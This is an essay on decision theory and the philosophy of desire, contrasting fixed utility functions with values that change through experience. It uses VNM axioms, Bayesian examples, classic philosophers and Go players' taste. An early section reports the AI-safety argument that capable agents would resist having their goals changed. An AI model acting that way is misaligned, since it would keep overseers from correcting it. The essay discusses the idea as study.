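# Are human goals fixed utilities plus beliefs, or felt values that change with experience?

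## What are the two pictures of human wanting?

Decision theory is the study of how people choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what will follow. It usually describes a person by a utility function and a set of beliefs, expressed as probabilities. The utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. In the fixed-utility model, this function never changes, and experience alters only the beliefs. On a rival view, many of people's desires for things for their own sake grow, fade or shift to a different object as people live with them. Such desires are called updating values. Many people recognise themselves in this view, but it has no agreed formal statement, whereas the fixed-utility model has had an exact mathematical core since the 1940s.

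### The exchange of November 2023

In November 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, posted *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI. He argued that an AI system able to finish long projects in a messy world will have to keep turning back towards some target whatever gets in its way, and he called that pattern "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. People don't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples, and they wouldn't need a theory of how it worked inside. Soares made no claim about inner states, but he thought that humans fit the pattern, since they keep finding new ways to eat well and impress their friends after the old ways stop working.

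One commenter replied with a puzzle about her own goals. Some, such as getting calories and keeping a normal body temperature, had hardly changed since she was a newborn. Many others came and went, and nothing in her tried to protect them. She compared these to businesses in a well-functioning economy. A firm that makes apple pies appears when pies sell for more than the apples and labour cost, and it closes when they no longer do, without anyone making its survival a permanent cause. Similarly, she wanted to get outdoors every day for its own sake, but only while there was "profit" in it.

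This is puzzling because there is a simple argument that agents should protect their goals. Suppose someone wants above all to see a cathedral finished, and is offered a pill that would make her indifferent to cathedrals. Given what she wants now, she should refuse it, because taking it would make her stop working on the cathedral and so make its completion less likely. The same argument applies to nearly any goal, which is why writers on AI expect capable agents with very different aims to share a drive to keep those aims as they are, yet the commenter showed no sign of a drive to preserve their love of the outdoors.

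It also shows that Soares's notion of wanting conflates persistence in pursuing a goal with persistence in having that goal. A person can go out in sleet because she wants her daily walk, yet not much mind whether she will still want one next year.

Another participant objected that pie-makers mostly want money and status, so the pie business is only a means to ends that do persist. A third answered that the line between means and ends is not clear in humans. The commenter agreed, and gave an example that is now associated with the idea: a Go player's sense of "elegant" moves, which feels more or less intrinsic, "pays rent" and updates with experience. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. It has far too many possible continuations to calculate, so strong players rely on a trained eye for good shape.

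She guessed, though she said she was not confident, that most human wants are of this sort, and that they may be a more basic mathematical structure than a fixed utility function combined with changing beliefs. She wished she knew "a simple math for them". One person replied that the math already exists in active inference, a neuroscience theory in which wants have nearly the same form as beliefs.

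### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The structure she hoped to replace goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern. Their version of expected utility, together with Leonard Savage's extension of it in the 1950s, became the dominant economic model of individual decision-making, as Moscati recounts in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*.

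Their starting point is a person's preferences among gambles. A gamble, or lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the outcomes can be anything at all, from sums of money to events. A gamble may also have further gambles among its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences:

- Completeness: faced with any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. She never simply lacks a view.
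- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B for certain. This rules out prizes so wonderful, or disasters so dreadful, that no odds could balance them.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when someone dilutes both with the same chance of a third thing. Suppose a coin decides. On tails she gets C either way, so her choice should turn on what she gets on heads.

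Anyone who meets these conditions has preferences that a utility function can represent, meaning she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* summarizes the result as the claim that rational decision making is best-average-case decision making. The average is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

The numbers come from how a person ranks gambles. Suppose Joan can spend Saturday afternoon on a walk or at the cinema. She likes a dry walk best and a wet walk least, with the cinema in between. We can assign 10 to the dry walk and 0 to the wet walk, though these two numbers are arbitrary, like the ones assigned to the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer. Continuity implies that Joan finds some gamble between a dry walk and a wet one exactly as good as the cinema. If that gamble has a 60% chance of a dry walk, the cinema is worth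 6.

In any more complicated gamble over the three outcomes, independence allows Joan to replace the cinema, wherever it is a prize, with the 60-40 gamble that she finds equally good. This leaves only some overall chance of a dry walk, with a wet walk otherwise. Independence also implies that she prefers whichever gamble gives the dry walk the larger overall chance. That chance, times ten, is the gamble's expected utility, and this is the core of the proof.

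So a utility of 6 summarizes how Joan trades off risks. It doesn't measure how much pleasure she feels, and the proof doesn't require her to have a number in her head. According to Wikipedia's *Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem* (2010), the theorem puts preferences on an interval scale, where only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

### Where the beliefs come in

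EconPort's teaching page *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory* points out that in von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, the person knows the probabilities for certain. Joan doesn't know the probabilities of the weather for certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several ways to understand the probabilities in an expected utility: as objective chances, as the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, or as the degrees of belief that the person actually has. Frank Ramsey, Savage and Richard Jeffrey understood them in the last way. The fixed-utility model needs degrees of belief because experience has to change something, and the utilities are fixed.

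Conditioning is the Bayesian rule for changing them. When Joan learns some piece of evidence, her new probability for rain should equal her old probability for rain given that evidence:

P(rain given cloud) = P(cloud given rain) × P(rain) ÷ P(cloud)

Suppose she starts the day thinking there is a 30% chance of rain, and at breakfast she sees dark cloud over the hills. She knows that such cloud appears on 70% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Out of 100 days like this one, 30 are rainy and 21 of those begin with cloud, while 70 are dry and 14 of those begin with cloud. So 21 of the 35 cloudy mornings turn to rain, and her probability of rain rises to 60%.

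Before breakfast the walk had an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, against 6 for the cinema, so she meant to walk. After breakfast the walk is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she goes to the cinema. Her plan has changed, but her utilities have stayed the same. Many everyday changes of mind look like this, as do many in Go. *Rationality Lessons in the Game of Go*, an essay by a player, warns that a safe group of stones can come under threat when nearby fighting strengthens the opponent. Players must therefore keep revising their judgement of which groups are safe, though the aim of the game stays the same.

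Neither the theorem nor the rule, though, gives any reason to think that utilities stay constant. The four axioms constrain only the preferences a person has at a single time, even when those preferences are about future outcomes. Joan could satisfy every axiom on Monday with one utility function and every axiom on Friday with another. Conditioning updates only probabilities. The constancy of the utility function is therefore an extra assumption, which someone can reject without rejecting the theorem.

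### A month of walking

Now suppose Joan walks every day for a month, in all weathers, and comes to like the sound of rain on her hood and having the hills to herself. A wet walk is now worth 5 to her, while a dry walk is still worth 10 and the cinema 6. She sees the same cloud at breakfast and again thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. The expected value of the walk is now 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is more than the cinema's 6, so she goes for the walk.

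| Situation | Chance of rain | Worth of a wet walk | Expected utility of walking | Cinema | Joan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cloud | 30% | 0 | 7 | 6 | Walk |
| After the cloud | 60% | 0 | 4 | 6 | Cinema |
| After the cloud, a month later | 60% | 5 | 7 | 6 | Walk |

This is a case of an updating value only if the wet walk is worth 5 to Joan *in itself*. If she had bought a better coat, the outcome would be different, a wet walk in a good coat, and her tastes might not have changed. If she had read that walking in the rain is good for the heart, the change would be in her beliefs about what wet walks lead to. A defender of the fixed-utility model can go further and say that she has merely discovered something she would have liked all along.

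A neighbour who sees Joan set off under a dark sky cannot tell whether she has grown fond of rain or has failed to notice the cloud. If she put the chance of rain at 30%, her old utilities would also favour the walk, by 7 to 6. The neighbour could offer her a bet on rain to find her probability. He could also ask what known chance of a dry walk, with a wet walk otherwise, she finds as good as the cinema. A month ago she needed a 60% chance of a dry walk, but now 20% is enough, since 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.

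That answer would show that her preferences have changed, but not which of her values changed. Because the zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, Joan's new preferences fit another set of numbers equally well, with the dry walk at 10, the wet walk at 0 and the cinema at 2. On this description, she dislikes rain as much as before but values the cinema less. Both descriptions imply the same choices among gambles over the three outcomes. So the claim that she has come to value wet walks has to rest on something besides her ranking of gambles, and the natural candidate is how the walks now feel to her. This is a reason to take felt value seriously, although a strict behaviourist could reply that the two descriptions differ only in words.

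### Four features of an updating value

The commenter's phrase about elegant moves packs several properties together, and some wants have one without the others.

The person feels an updating value as an end. Philosophers have long distinguished final value, which a thing has for someone as an end, from instrumental value, which it has only as a means to something else. On LessWrong, the usual word for final is "terminal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) makes the same distinction among desires, and adds that someone can want a thing intrinsically without wanting it *only* for its own sake. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would sleep badly otherwise. The entry also describes realizer desires, which are desires for an instance of the end. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to shout at a noisy drunk because they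 see keeping quiet as an instance of being tolerant, not as a means to it.

Final values need not be fixed. When someone gives reasons for wanting a thing, and then reasons for those reasons, the chain stops at their final values. Ten years ago it may have stopped somewhere else. The encyclopedia's example is a man who intrinsically wants the Columbus Blue Jackets, an ice hockey team, to win. He was not born wanting this. Psychological hedonists, who think that people intrinsically desire only pleasure, would deny that his wish is final. But anyone who accepts that it is final must also accept that people can acquire final values.

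An updating value also persists because of its results, but that doesn't make it a means to them, since a person's reason for wanting something can differ from the cause that keeps the want alive. Joan doesn't walk in the rain in order to stay cheerful, but if a month of it had left her chilled and miserable, she would probably never have come to like it. Results are easy to define for a firm, which has its profits, and for a Go player, who wins or loses. They are much vaguer for a love of the outdoors, and the commenter's word "profit" is so far only a metaphor. She extended it a long way, suggesting that money and status might themselves be wants that hold together only while they benefit something smaller underneath, so that a person might have no permanent ends at any level.

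A felt value changes with experience. The change may be in how strongly a person wants something or in what they want. The commenter's example of the second was a boy who cares about playing good, fun video games, and whose idea of which games those are keeps shifting as he gets better at them. People do more for the children they love when they are wide awake and in a good mood than when they are low or half asleep, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, such swings hardly seem to be changes in how much they want the children to flourish. They are changes in how strongly the want affects action. A shift counts as an update to the value only if it outlasts the mood and comes from what the person has lived through.

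Finally, it does not resist change. This feature set off the exchange and is also the shakiest. Another participant reported that his goals for money and status, and even how much he cared about his family, had changed a good deal over the years, which supports the commenter. But he also said that at various times he would have altered himself, if he could, to pursue his goal at the time harder. One such goal, becoming really good at a particular skill, turned out to be fleeting. If he was right about himself, people would protect some of their wants from change if they could, and those wants fade mainly because people can't protect them. Two people's introspection in a comment thread can't show which pattern is more common. It does suggest separating whether a want changes from whether the person would resist the change, since someone's wants can change often even if they would have prevented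 each change.

### Behaviour, mechanism and rationality

Disputes about the fixed-utility model go wrong in a predictable way, because three different claims share its vocabulary.

One is the claim that people choose *as if* they were maximising a single utility function. Machina's *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (2008) allows for this reading by saying that the individual "possesses (or acts as if possessing)" the function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern similarly traced the problems their book addresses to the search for an exact description of how individuals pursue a maximum of utility. Somebody who makes only the behavioural claim need not care what goes on inside Joan's head. Some economists go further and hold that a preference is nothing beyond the choices that reveal it. The newer text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* cites recent defences of this position,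 at least within empirical economics.

Another, much stronger reading is a claim about how minds work. On this reading, Joan actually stores her values separately from her probabilities, and experience can change only the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a kind of judgement that explains a person's choices, so they already accept that something inside a person explains her behaviour. But Joan doesn't need stored utilities, let alone permanent ones, to judge that she would rather walk. The commenter's guess about elegant moves is also a claim about how minds work. She was proposing a different mental mechanism, which people could have even if their choices over a single afternoon fitted the axioms perfectly.

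The remaining claim is that a person who breaks the axioms, or lets her utilities drift, is making a mistake. Machina calls expected utility the predominant theory both of how people choose under risk and of how they should choose. Even as advice, some of the axioms are less secure than others. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, since a person may have no view on whether she would rather be a cellist or a vet. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that she could fill in the missing preferences without breaking any requirement that rationality does impose.

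Evidence for or against one of these claims may not bear on the others. If psychologists find people with circular preferences, that counts against the behavioural claim, but someone who accepts the axioms as advice will answer that people should choose better. If a philosopher proves that a clever trader can take all the savings of anyone whose tastes drift, she has given Joan a reason to want steady tastes, but no evidence that Joan has them. And even if Joan's brain computes nothing resembling an expected utility, her decisions about whether to go to the cinema might still match the results of that calculation in a wide range of ordinary situations.

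## Are these wants only means to fixed ends?

A defender of the fixed-utility model can extend the objection about pie-makers, who mostly want money and status, to every want that comes and goes. On this view, a person who loses such a want has only changed her mind about how to achieve her real ends, such as status, security and family, which remain the same.

Suppose Daniel, who has high blood pressure, starts walking for an hour each morning because his doctor tells him to. He finds it dull for the first few weeks. A year later he looks forward to it and feels he has missed something on days when he can't go. According to the instrumental objection, he still wants what he wanted on the first morning, plus perhaps a few other benefits he has since discovered.

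### Walking for the sake of health

David Hume used nearly the same example. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful, but if you ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx quotes this passage in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) to support a recent and unusually exact account of how some values serve others. He is addressing the problem that an AI system learning what people want from their behavior will never see them act on most of their wants. For instance, he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one.

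People guess such things about each other easily. De Font-Reaulx knows nothing about Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom either, since it would threaten health and bodily integrity, which he has good reason to think the cousin values. He concludes that human values are not an irreducible jumble. They depend on one another through beliefs about cause and effect, so an observer can infer some of them from others. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as:

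V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is the intrinsic, or final, value of *o*. Each Impact term is the difference that *o* makes to the expected value of some further outcome *x*. In the simplest version, this is how good things will be with respect to *x* if *o* happens, minus how good they will be if it doesn't.

Let *o* be Daniel's habit of walking, and let *x* be going the next ten years without a heart attack. We can value *x* at 100 and having a heart attack at 0. Daniel thinks he has a 90% chance of avoiding one if he walks and an 80% chance if he doesn't, so the impact is 90 − 80 = 10. At first the walking itself bores him, so r is −3 and the total is 7, which is enough for him to walk. After a year r has risen to 5 and the total is 15.

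Now suppose a new pill gives Daniel a 95% chance whether he walks or not, so the impact of walking falls to zero. In his first month, that would have left him with −3, and he would have stopped walking. A year later, it leaves him with 5, so he keeps walking.

So de Font-Reaulx's formula allows a want to start as a means and become an end. It includes the term r because a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, but the arithmetic allows r to change over time. To defend the fixed-utility model, the objector has to add that intrinsic values never change, and the scorpion example doesn't support that assumption. Someone who knew Daniel's basic values could have predicted that he would take his doctor's advice. They could hardly have predicted that he would come to love walking while his sister, who had the same blood pressure and got the same advice, continued to hate it.

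The objector can reply that the pill removes only one benefit. Perhaps the walks also help Daniel sleep and give him twenty minutes with a neighbour, and these add up to 5 while r is zero. Someone can always suggest another benefit, so no version of the test is conclusive. But as the list gets longer, the suggested benefits become harder to separate from the walk. Daniel could get sleep and company in other ways, but he can get the pleasure of walking over the hill in the early light only by taking that walk, and it is odd to call the walk a means to that pleasure. In *Choosing Ends*, David Schmidtz (2008) calls the object of a realizer desire, as defined in the previous section, a "constitutive end". An example is a two-mile run that someone takes as their aerobic exercise.

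A better form of the objection is that Daniel's fixed end may be something general, like an enjoyable morning, and he has merely learned that walking provides one. We could test this by offering him a substitute. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2000) argues in *Some Mysteries of Love* that someone who wants to help the poor could reasonably pick a poor person at random, whereas someone who loves a particular person will not accept an equivalent replacement. If Daniel would happily trade his walks for any hobby he expected to enjoy as much, his end is the general one, but if he would feel the trade as a loss, he wants the walks themselves. The objection is probably right about a fair number of wants that feel like ends, but we have no reason to expect it to be right about all of them.

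### How a means becomes an end

John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), thought that one of the most familiar facts about people was that they come to want for its own sake what they first wanted as a means. Money, he wrote, is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and its worth lies in what it will buy. Yet people come to want it for itself, and their desire to have it can keep growing while their desires for the things it would buy fade. This last detail is hard to reconcile with the instrumental objection, because a miser who valued money only as a means should value it less as he lost interest in everything he could spend it on.

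Mill explained this by association. Money has accompanied so many satisfactions that the miser comes to find satisfaction in the money itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar modern idea. A baby who is regularly fed and changed after its mother appears comes to want her there for her own sake. The baby doesn't have to notice the connection.

But Mill also claimed that people desire nothing except happiness, and he tried to reconcile the two claims by saying that money and virtue become *parts* of a person's happiness. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore called this a naked contradiction. If happiness means pleasure and the absence of pain, then coins are not part of it. Mill's defence was that desiring a thing for itself and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same fact under two names. Even if that is true, it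 doesn't follow that pleasure is what the person wants. Daniel wants to go for a walk tomorrow, and he can find the idea pleasant without the pleasure being what he wants.

Mill sometimes seems to use "happiness" more loosely, to mean a whole made up of whatever someone has come to want for its own sake. That avoids Moore's objection, but it doesn't help a defender of fixed ends, because Daniel's happiness, though still called by the same name, now includes something it didn't two years ago.

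The American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, kept Mill's observation but dropped the attempt to trace everything back to happiness. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, as a tree grows from a seed that no longer feeds it. He called this functional autonomy. For example, a sailor who went to sea to earn a living may become a rich banker and still long for the sea. A good workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when shoddy work pays better. A student picks a course because it meets at a convenient hour and ends up absorbed in the subject for life.

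Allport also drew on experiments, which are less helpful than the anecdotes. Rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. In another study, W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears by applying collodion, a sticky solution, twice, four days apart. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still making many more cleaning movements than normal. These results are good evidence that behaviour can outlast its original cause, but poor evidence that the behaviour has become an end, because a rat can keep scratching without being fond of it. Mill had already observed that people often keep doing something from habit when they no longer desire it for itself.

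Allport's list of autonomous motives includes tics and phobias alongside the love of music. So functional autonomy is enough to refute the claim that Daniel *must* still be walking for his blood pressure, but it doesn't show whether he loves the walks or just can't stop taking them. It also tends to make acquired motives too resistant to change. One of Allport's examples is a businessman who works himself into ill health, and sometimes back into poverty, to carry on his plans, whereas an updating value is supposed to weaken when acting on it is no longer worthwhile.

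William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to a few inborn instincts, raised an objection that applies directly to Daniel. If habits turn into motives, the most practised habits should be the strongest motives. But people walk, talk and dress themselves for decades, nearly always for some other reason. Allport replied that only unfinished skills have driving power, which is why a toddler walks for the sake of walking but an adult usually doesn't. Art, science and love continue to motivate people because nobody ever completes them.

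In a footnote, though, Allport conceded that a liking for walks can sometimes sustain itself. This is a problem for his reply, because Daniel mastered walking more than fifty years ago. Perhaps he stays interested because there is something on the walk that he never finishes, such as learning the birds or watching the hedges change. Or perhaps being unfinished is only one of several things that can sustain an interest.

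### Why it helps to have final ends

Acquiring final ends is something that happens to people, and Frankfurt and Schmidtz argue that it also does them good. This gives the objector a new argument, because the ends may then seem to be means to that good.

Frankfurt (2009), in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (first published in 1992), argues that someone without final ends would have nothing to do that mattered to him, so having such ends is useful whether or not he reaches them. In an example from the essay that Schmidtz quotes, a person could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. A life devoted to that, with no other meaningful activity, would be less meaningful than one devoted to a smaller good that required complex and varied work. On this view, people need ends partly because they need something to keep them busy.

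Schmidtz builds a theory of rational choice on a similar thought. His main example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. He calls her goal a *maieutic* end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by giving birth to other ends. Once she settles on surgery, she has achieved the goal of choosing a career and no longer has it to pursue. Her goal is now surgery, and she may well pursue it for its own sake. If she had chosen surgery purely for the prestige, she would lose her reason to be a surgeon when she stopped caring about prestige.

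Someone's reasons for acquiring an end can differ from their reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz says he may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it would help him get a university job. He asks whether it is plausible that there is no chance he will still want to write after he retires.

Daniel could have done something similar. In his first month, he might suspect that he will give up by winter unless he starts to enjoy himself, so he buys a bird guide and finds a prettier route. Schmidtz gives a similar example about diet, in which someone is healthier eating broccoli for the taste than eating it for their health. The plan works, and Daniel comes to love walking. He cultivated that love because it would be useful, and it is, but on the four hundredth morning he goes out because he loves walking. Coming to love the walks was a means to an end, but that leaves open how he values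 the walks themselves.

One might still doubt that people can keep their reasons for choosing an end separate from their reasons for pursuing it. Schmidtz's critics suggest that Kate operates on patients in order to have a career, for the same reasons that once led her to choose one. Schmidtz admits that some people are like this, such as someone who settles on a job and then does it only to keep busy. But whether anyone's reasons change between choosing an end and pursuing it is an empirical question that the definition of a final end doesn't settle.

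### Loving something on a condition

Suppose next that the walks start to damage Daniel's knees. He would stop taking them and try to stop wanting them. Does this show that he was walking for his health all along?

Peter Railton discussed a close parallel in his 1984 paper *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He imagined a "sophisticated hedonist", a person who wants a happy life but knows that people who constantly calculate their own happiness tend not to achieve it. So he lets himself become attached to things. He loves a friend for her own sake, and when he sits by her hospital bed he is thinking about her. But his attachments meet what Railton called a counterfactual condition. He would not keep living this way if it weren't compatible with a happy life, and if the friendship began to do him real harm, he would start trying to change. As long as all goes well,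 he needn't think about the condition at all.

Saying that this makes the friendship a means to happiness confuses a condition with a purpose. De Font-Reaulx describes a person who values smoking because he wrongly believes that it does negligible damage to his health, and who otherwise would not smoke. Harmlessness is a condition of his wanting to smoke, but he does not smoke in order to avoid harming himself.

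Conditions and purposes also lead to different behaviour. If health is Daniel's purpose, he should drop the walks as soon as something else protects his heart a little better and takes less time. If health is only a condition, he will keep walking as long as his knees hold out. A patient who switches to a better blood pressure drug has lost nothing, but Daniel will miss the hill if he has to take up swimming.

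The argument depends on how strict the condition is. A man who would abandon any friend as soon as he expected slightly more happiness from another would act exactly like someone who valued friends only as a means to happiness, whatever he felt at a friend's bedside. We would be right to doubt that he loved anyone. A condition that sets only a minimum, such as "no serious harm", leaves room for love, but one that requires the best available result is very hard to distinguish from a purpose. Railton's hedonist is close to the line between the two because he wants his life to be as happy as possible. Railton can answer that people who drop their friends so readily don't get much happiness from friendship, so the hedonist does better with attachments that are slow to change. But those attachments will sometimes persist when he would be happier without them.

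Frankfurt describes a love with no such condition. He suspects that he would love his children even if they turned out to be ferociously wicked and loving them threatened his hope of a decent life. He also thinks that people can't stop loving something just by choosing to, though they can sometimes bring about conditions that make the love fade. Daniel, for example, can put his boots in the attic and wait for his love of walking to fade. A parent's love may survive circumstances that would end a love of walking, so even if some final values are updating values, others may not be.

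Christine Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers confuse conditions with purposes because they treat two contrasts as one. The first is between final and instrumental goods, and the second is between things that are good unconditionally and things that are good only if something else holds. Someone who conflates them will conclude that anything good only on condition that it is pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. But people can value something as an end even when its value depends on a condition. Her examples are handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people may treasure partly for their own sakes, though they wouldn't if the things were no use in a kitchen.

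Shelly Kagan defended a similar view in a 1998 paper, *Rethinking Intrinsic Value*. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen may be valuable as an end even though its value depends on what Lincoln did with it. Korsgaard and Kagan are writing about what is good, while the question about Daniel is what he wants, but the distinction applies to both. He wants to walk for the sake of walking, but only if it doesn't wreck his knees.

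### What do the revisions answer to?

The objector's last argument is a good one. When Daniel tries to get over his love of walking, he judges that the love has become bad for him. He must be judging it by some standard, presumably another of his ends. But if that end can change too, we can ask what standard it should be judged by. Either the series of standards stops at an end that never changes, or changes in what people want are mere drift, and Daniel's coming to love walking is not an improvement.

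The pragmatist philosopher John Dewey rejected the idea of a standard outside the process. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he argued that desires arise when something is wrong, and that an end is a plan for fixing it, which people test by acting on it. He borrowed a comic story from the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then keep burning down houses to get more. The pork still tastes as good, but they are wrong to fix its value without considering what it takes to get it. For Dewey, people learn whether an end is worth having partly by learning what it takes to reach and what else comes with it, as Daniel did when he set out to lower his blood pressure and discovered what a morning could be like.

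One objection is that a sedative can also remove the feeling that something is the matter. Dewey's best answer is that the test continues after the feeling has gone. The sedated man still has his old problems, plus whatever the drug has done to him, and these will show up in what happens next. This is a workable way to criticise particular ends, but it assumes that the man will still recognise his problems as problems when they show up.

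Elijah Millgram makes the comparison with evidence more explicit in *Practical Induction* (1997). He argues that people learn what matters much as they learn what the world is like, by generalising from experience. A person who could reason only from the ends he already had would cope badly with new circumstances, because those ends might have little to do with his new life. On Millgram's account, pleasure is evidence that something is worth wanting, and boredom is evidence against it. So when Daniel notices that he is enjoying the sixth week of walks, he learns something about what to want.

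This does not make pleasure the fixed end, because pleasure is only evidence of something else, just as a driver watches the fuel gauge without wanting the needle to point to "full" for its own sake. The harder question for Millgram is what pleasure is evidence of. If some things just are worth wanting, then Daniel has changed his beliefs about which things those are, and a defender of the fixed-utility model can credit him with a single permanent end, that of getting whatever is worth having. This end has so little content that on his first morning it could not have helped him decide whether to walk or stay in bed. But it is fixed, and Millgram's analogy makes it hard to deny that Daniel has it.

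Schmidtz tries to explain human goals without any permanently fixed end. People begin with some ends that they didn't choose, such as survival, and they resist losing these. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his taste for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else, but he has himself tied to the mast because they threaten his wish to live. Yet even that wish weakens in people who have nothing to live for. So people look for things to live for, which helps them survive, and they come to value survival for the sake of what they have found. Each end supports another, and none has to be taken as given. Schmidtz compares the starting points to launching pads, because people leave them behind. Frankfurt thinks that people can't ask how to live unless they already care about something, but he agrees that what they start from doesn't have to stay fixed.

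The objector may be right that whenever people revise an end, they judge it by some other end they hold steady. But it doesn't follow that they hold the same end steady every time, just as everyone has a mother but not the same one. At fifty-six, Daniel judges his walks by how they affect his health. At eighty, he may judge his health by whether he can still walk up the hill, and refuse a treatment that would give him two more years in a chair.

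The objector's best response is that both judgements serve a single deeper end, a good life, and that Daniel has learned how to weigh its parts. As with Millgram's "whatever is worth having", this end gives little guidance until more specific ends, such as health and walking, fill it in. Without it, though, Daniel at eighty can say only that he sees things better by his present standards, and anyone whose wants have changed can say the same. Schmidtz considers a chess grandmaster who is perfectly satisfied with his life because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. Schmidtz thinks we can still criticise the grandmaster's choices, because he may have less to live for than he could have had. But that criticism requires ranking lives by how much they give people to live for, which looks a lot like a fixed standard. A fixed end is therefore much more plausible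 as an account of what makes some changes improvements than as an account of what people want.

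## How does a Go player's sense of an elegant move change?

Go players can usually tell whether a change of taste is an improvement by checking whether it wins games. They also record their moves, and in 2016 a computer program upset many of their standards within months. So a player's sense of an elegant move, the commenter's example of a value that changes with experience, is one of the few such values we can study without relying entirely on introspection.

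### Good shape

Go players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. The empty crossings next to a stone are its liberties. Stones of the same color that are connected along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

Players say that stones have good shape when they work together efficiently. The standard example of bad shape is the empty triangle, in which black stones fill three crossings of a small square and the fourth is empty. Three stones in a straight line have eight liberties (adjacent empty crossings), but an empty triangle has only seven, because two of its stones share the empty crossing. The stone at the corner of the L is also nearly wasted, because it connects two stones that were more or less connected already. Without it, if White took one of the two crossings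 between them, Black could connect them by taking the other.

An experienced player sees the triangle and dislikes it without going through this reasoning. Teachers pass the judgement on with practice problems, records of old games and proverbs. According to one proverb, a *ponnuki*, the diamond of four stones left after capturing a single stone, is worth thirty points. Some proverbs contradict each other, and an empty triangle is occasionally the best move, so improving at Go includes learning when to ignore the proverbs.

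Go players also learn to see some moves as shameful. DeepMind (2017), the company that built the Go program AlphaGo, quotes a saying that the fourth line from the edge brings influence, the third brings territory, and the second brings only defeat. When AlphaGo played a row of stones along the second line, DeepMind commented that most players would have rejected it instantly, "unwilling to bear the ignominy". People don't usually talk about a miscalculation this way. The saying began as advice about winning, but it has become something like a sense of good manners.

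### What a player means by "elegant"

When Mina, a strong amateur, calls a move elegant, she may be predicting that it will work. Long practice has given her a feeling for which moves tend to work. If that is all she means, her sense of elegance is a belief, and the fixed-utility model can explain it.

Mina may instead be reporting that the position is easy to take in. *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding* reports on the brain's electrical activity in players of shogi, or Japanese chess, as they memorised positions of about twelve pieces. Some positions came from real games, and others had the same pieces scrambled. The researchers concluded that experts grasp real positions by quickly processing the overall formation and its details at the same time. A position that Mina can read this easily might please her even if she is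 losing.

Or Mina may care about beauty apart from the result. In de Font-Reaulx's formula, a move's beauty is part of *r*, the value the move has as an end, which is separate from the forecast of how it affects her chance of winning. Suppose a win is worth 100 to her and a loss 0. She thinks a graceful move gives her a 50% chance of winning and a clumsy one 48%, so she plays the graceful move. We can't infer anything about *r* from that choice. Then a program convinces her that the clumsy move gives her a 52% chance. If beauty is worth nothing to her, she switches. If the graceful move's beauty is worth 3 to her, its total is 53, so she still plays it.

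We could test whether a Go player's values have changed by offering her two moves that she believes are equally likely to win. If she chose the graceful one last year and chooses the other now, her beliefs about winning can't explain the difference. A change in how easily she reads the shapes still might, but that may not be a competing explanation, since reading a shape easily could be what makes her find it beautiful.

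### Shogi players in the scanner

Brain imaging provides some evidence about the forecasts. In a 2011 study of how shogi players choose moves at a glance, Xiaohong Wan and colleagues at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, scanned 17 professionals and 17 high-ranking amateurs to track blood flow in their brains. *The Neural System of Postdecision Evaluation in Rostral Frontal Cortex* (Wan, Cheng and Tanaka, 2016) describes the study's main tasks. Players saw a checkmate problem for one second, then had two seconds to pick the first move of the solution from four options. Each player attempted 180 problems, all newly composed so that they couldn't rely on memory. In 60 control trials, they only had to find the king. Afterwards, they retried 30 of the problems they had failed, with up to eight seconds per problem.

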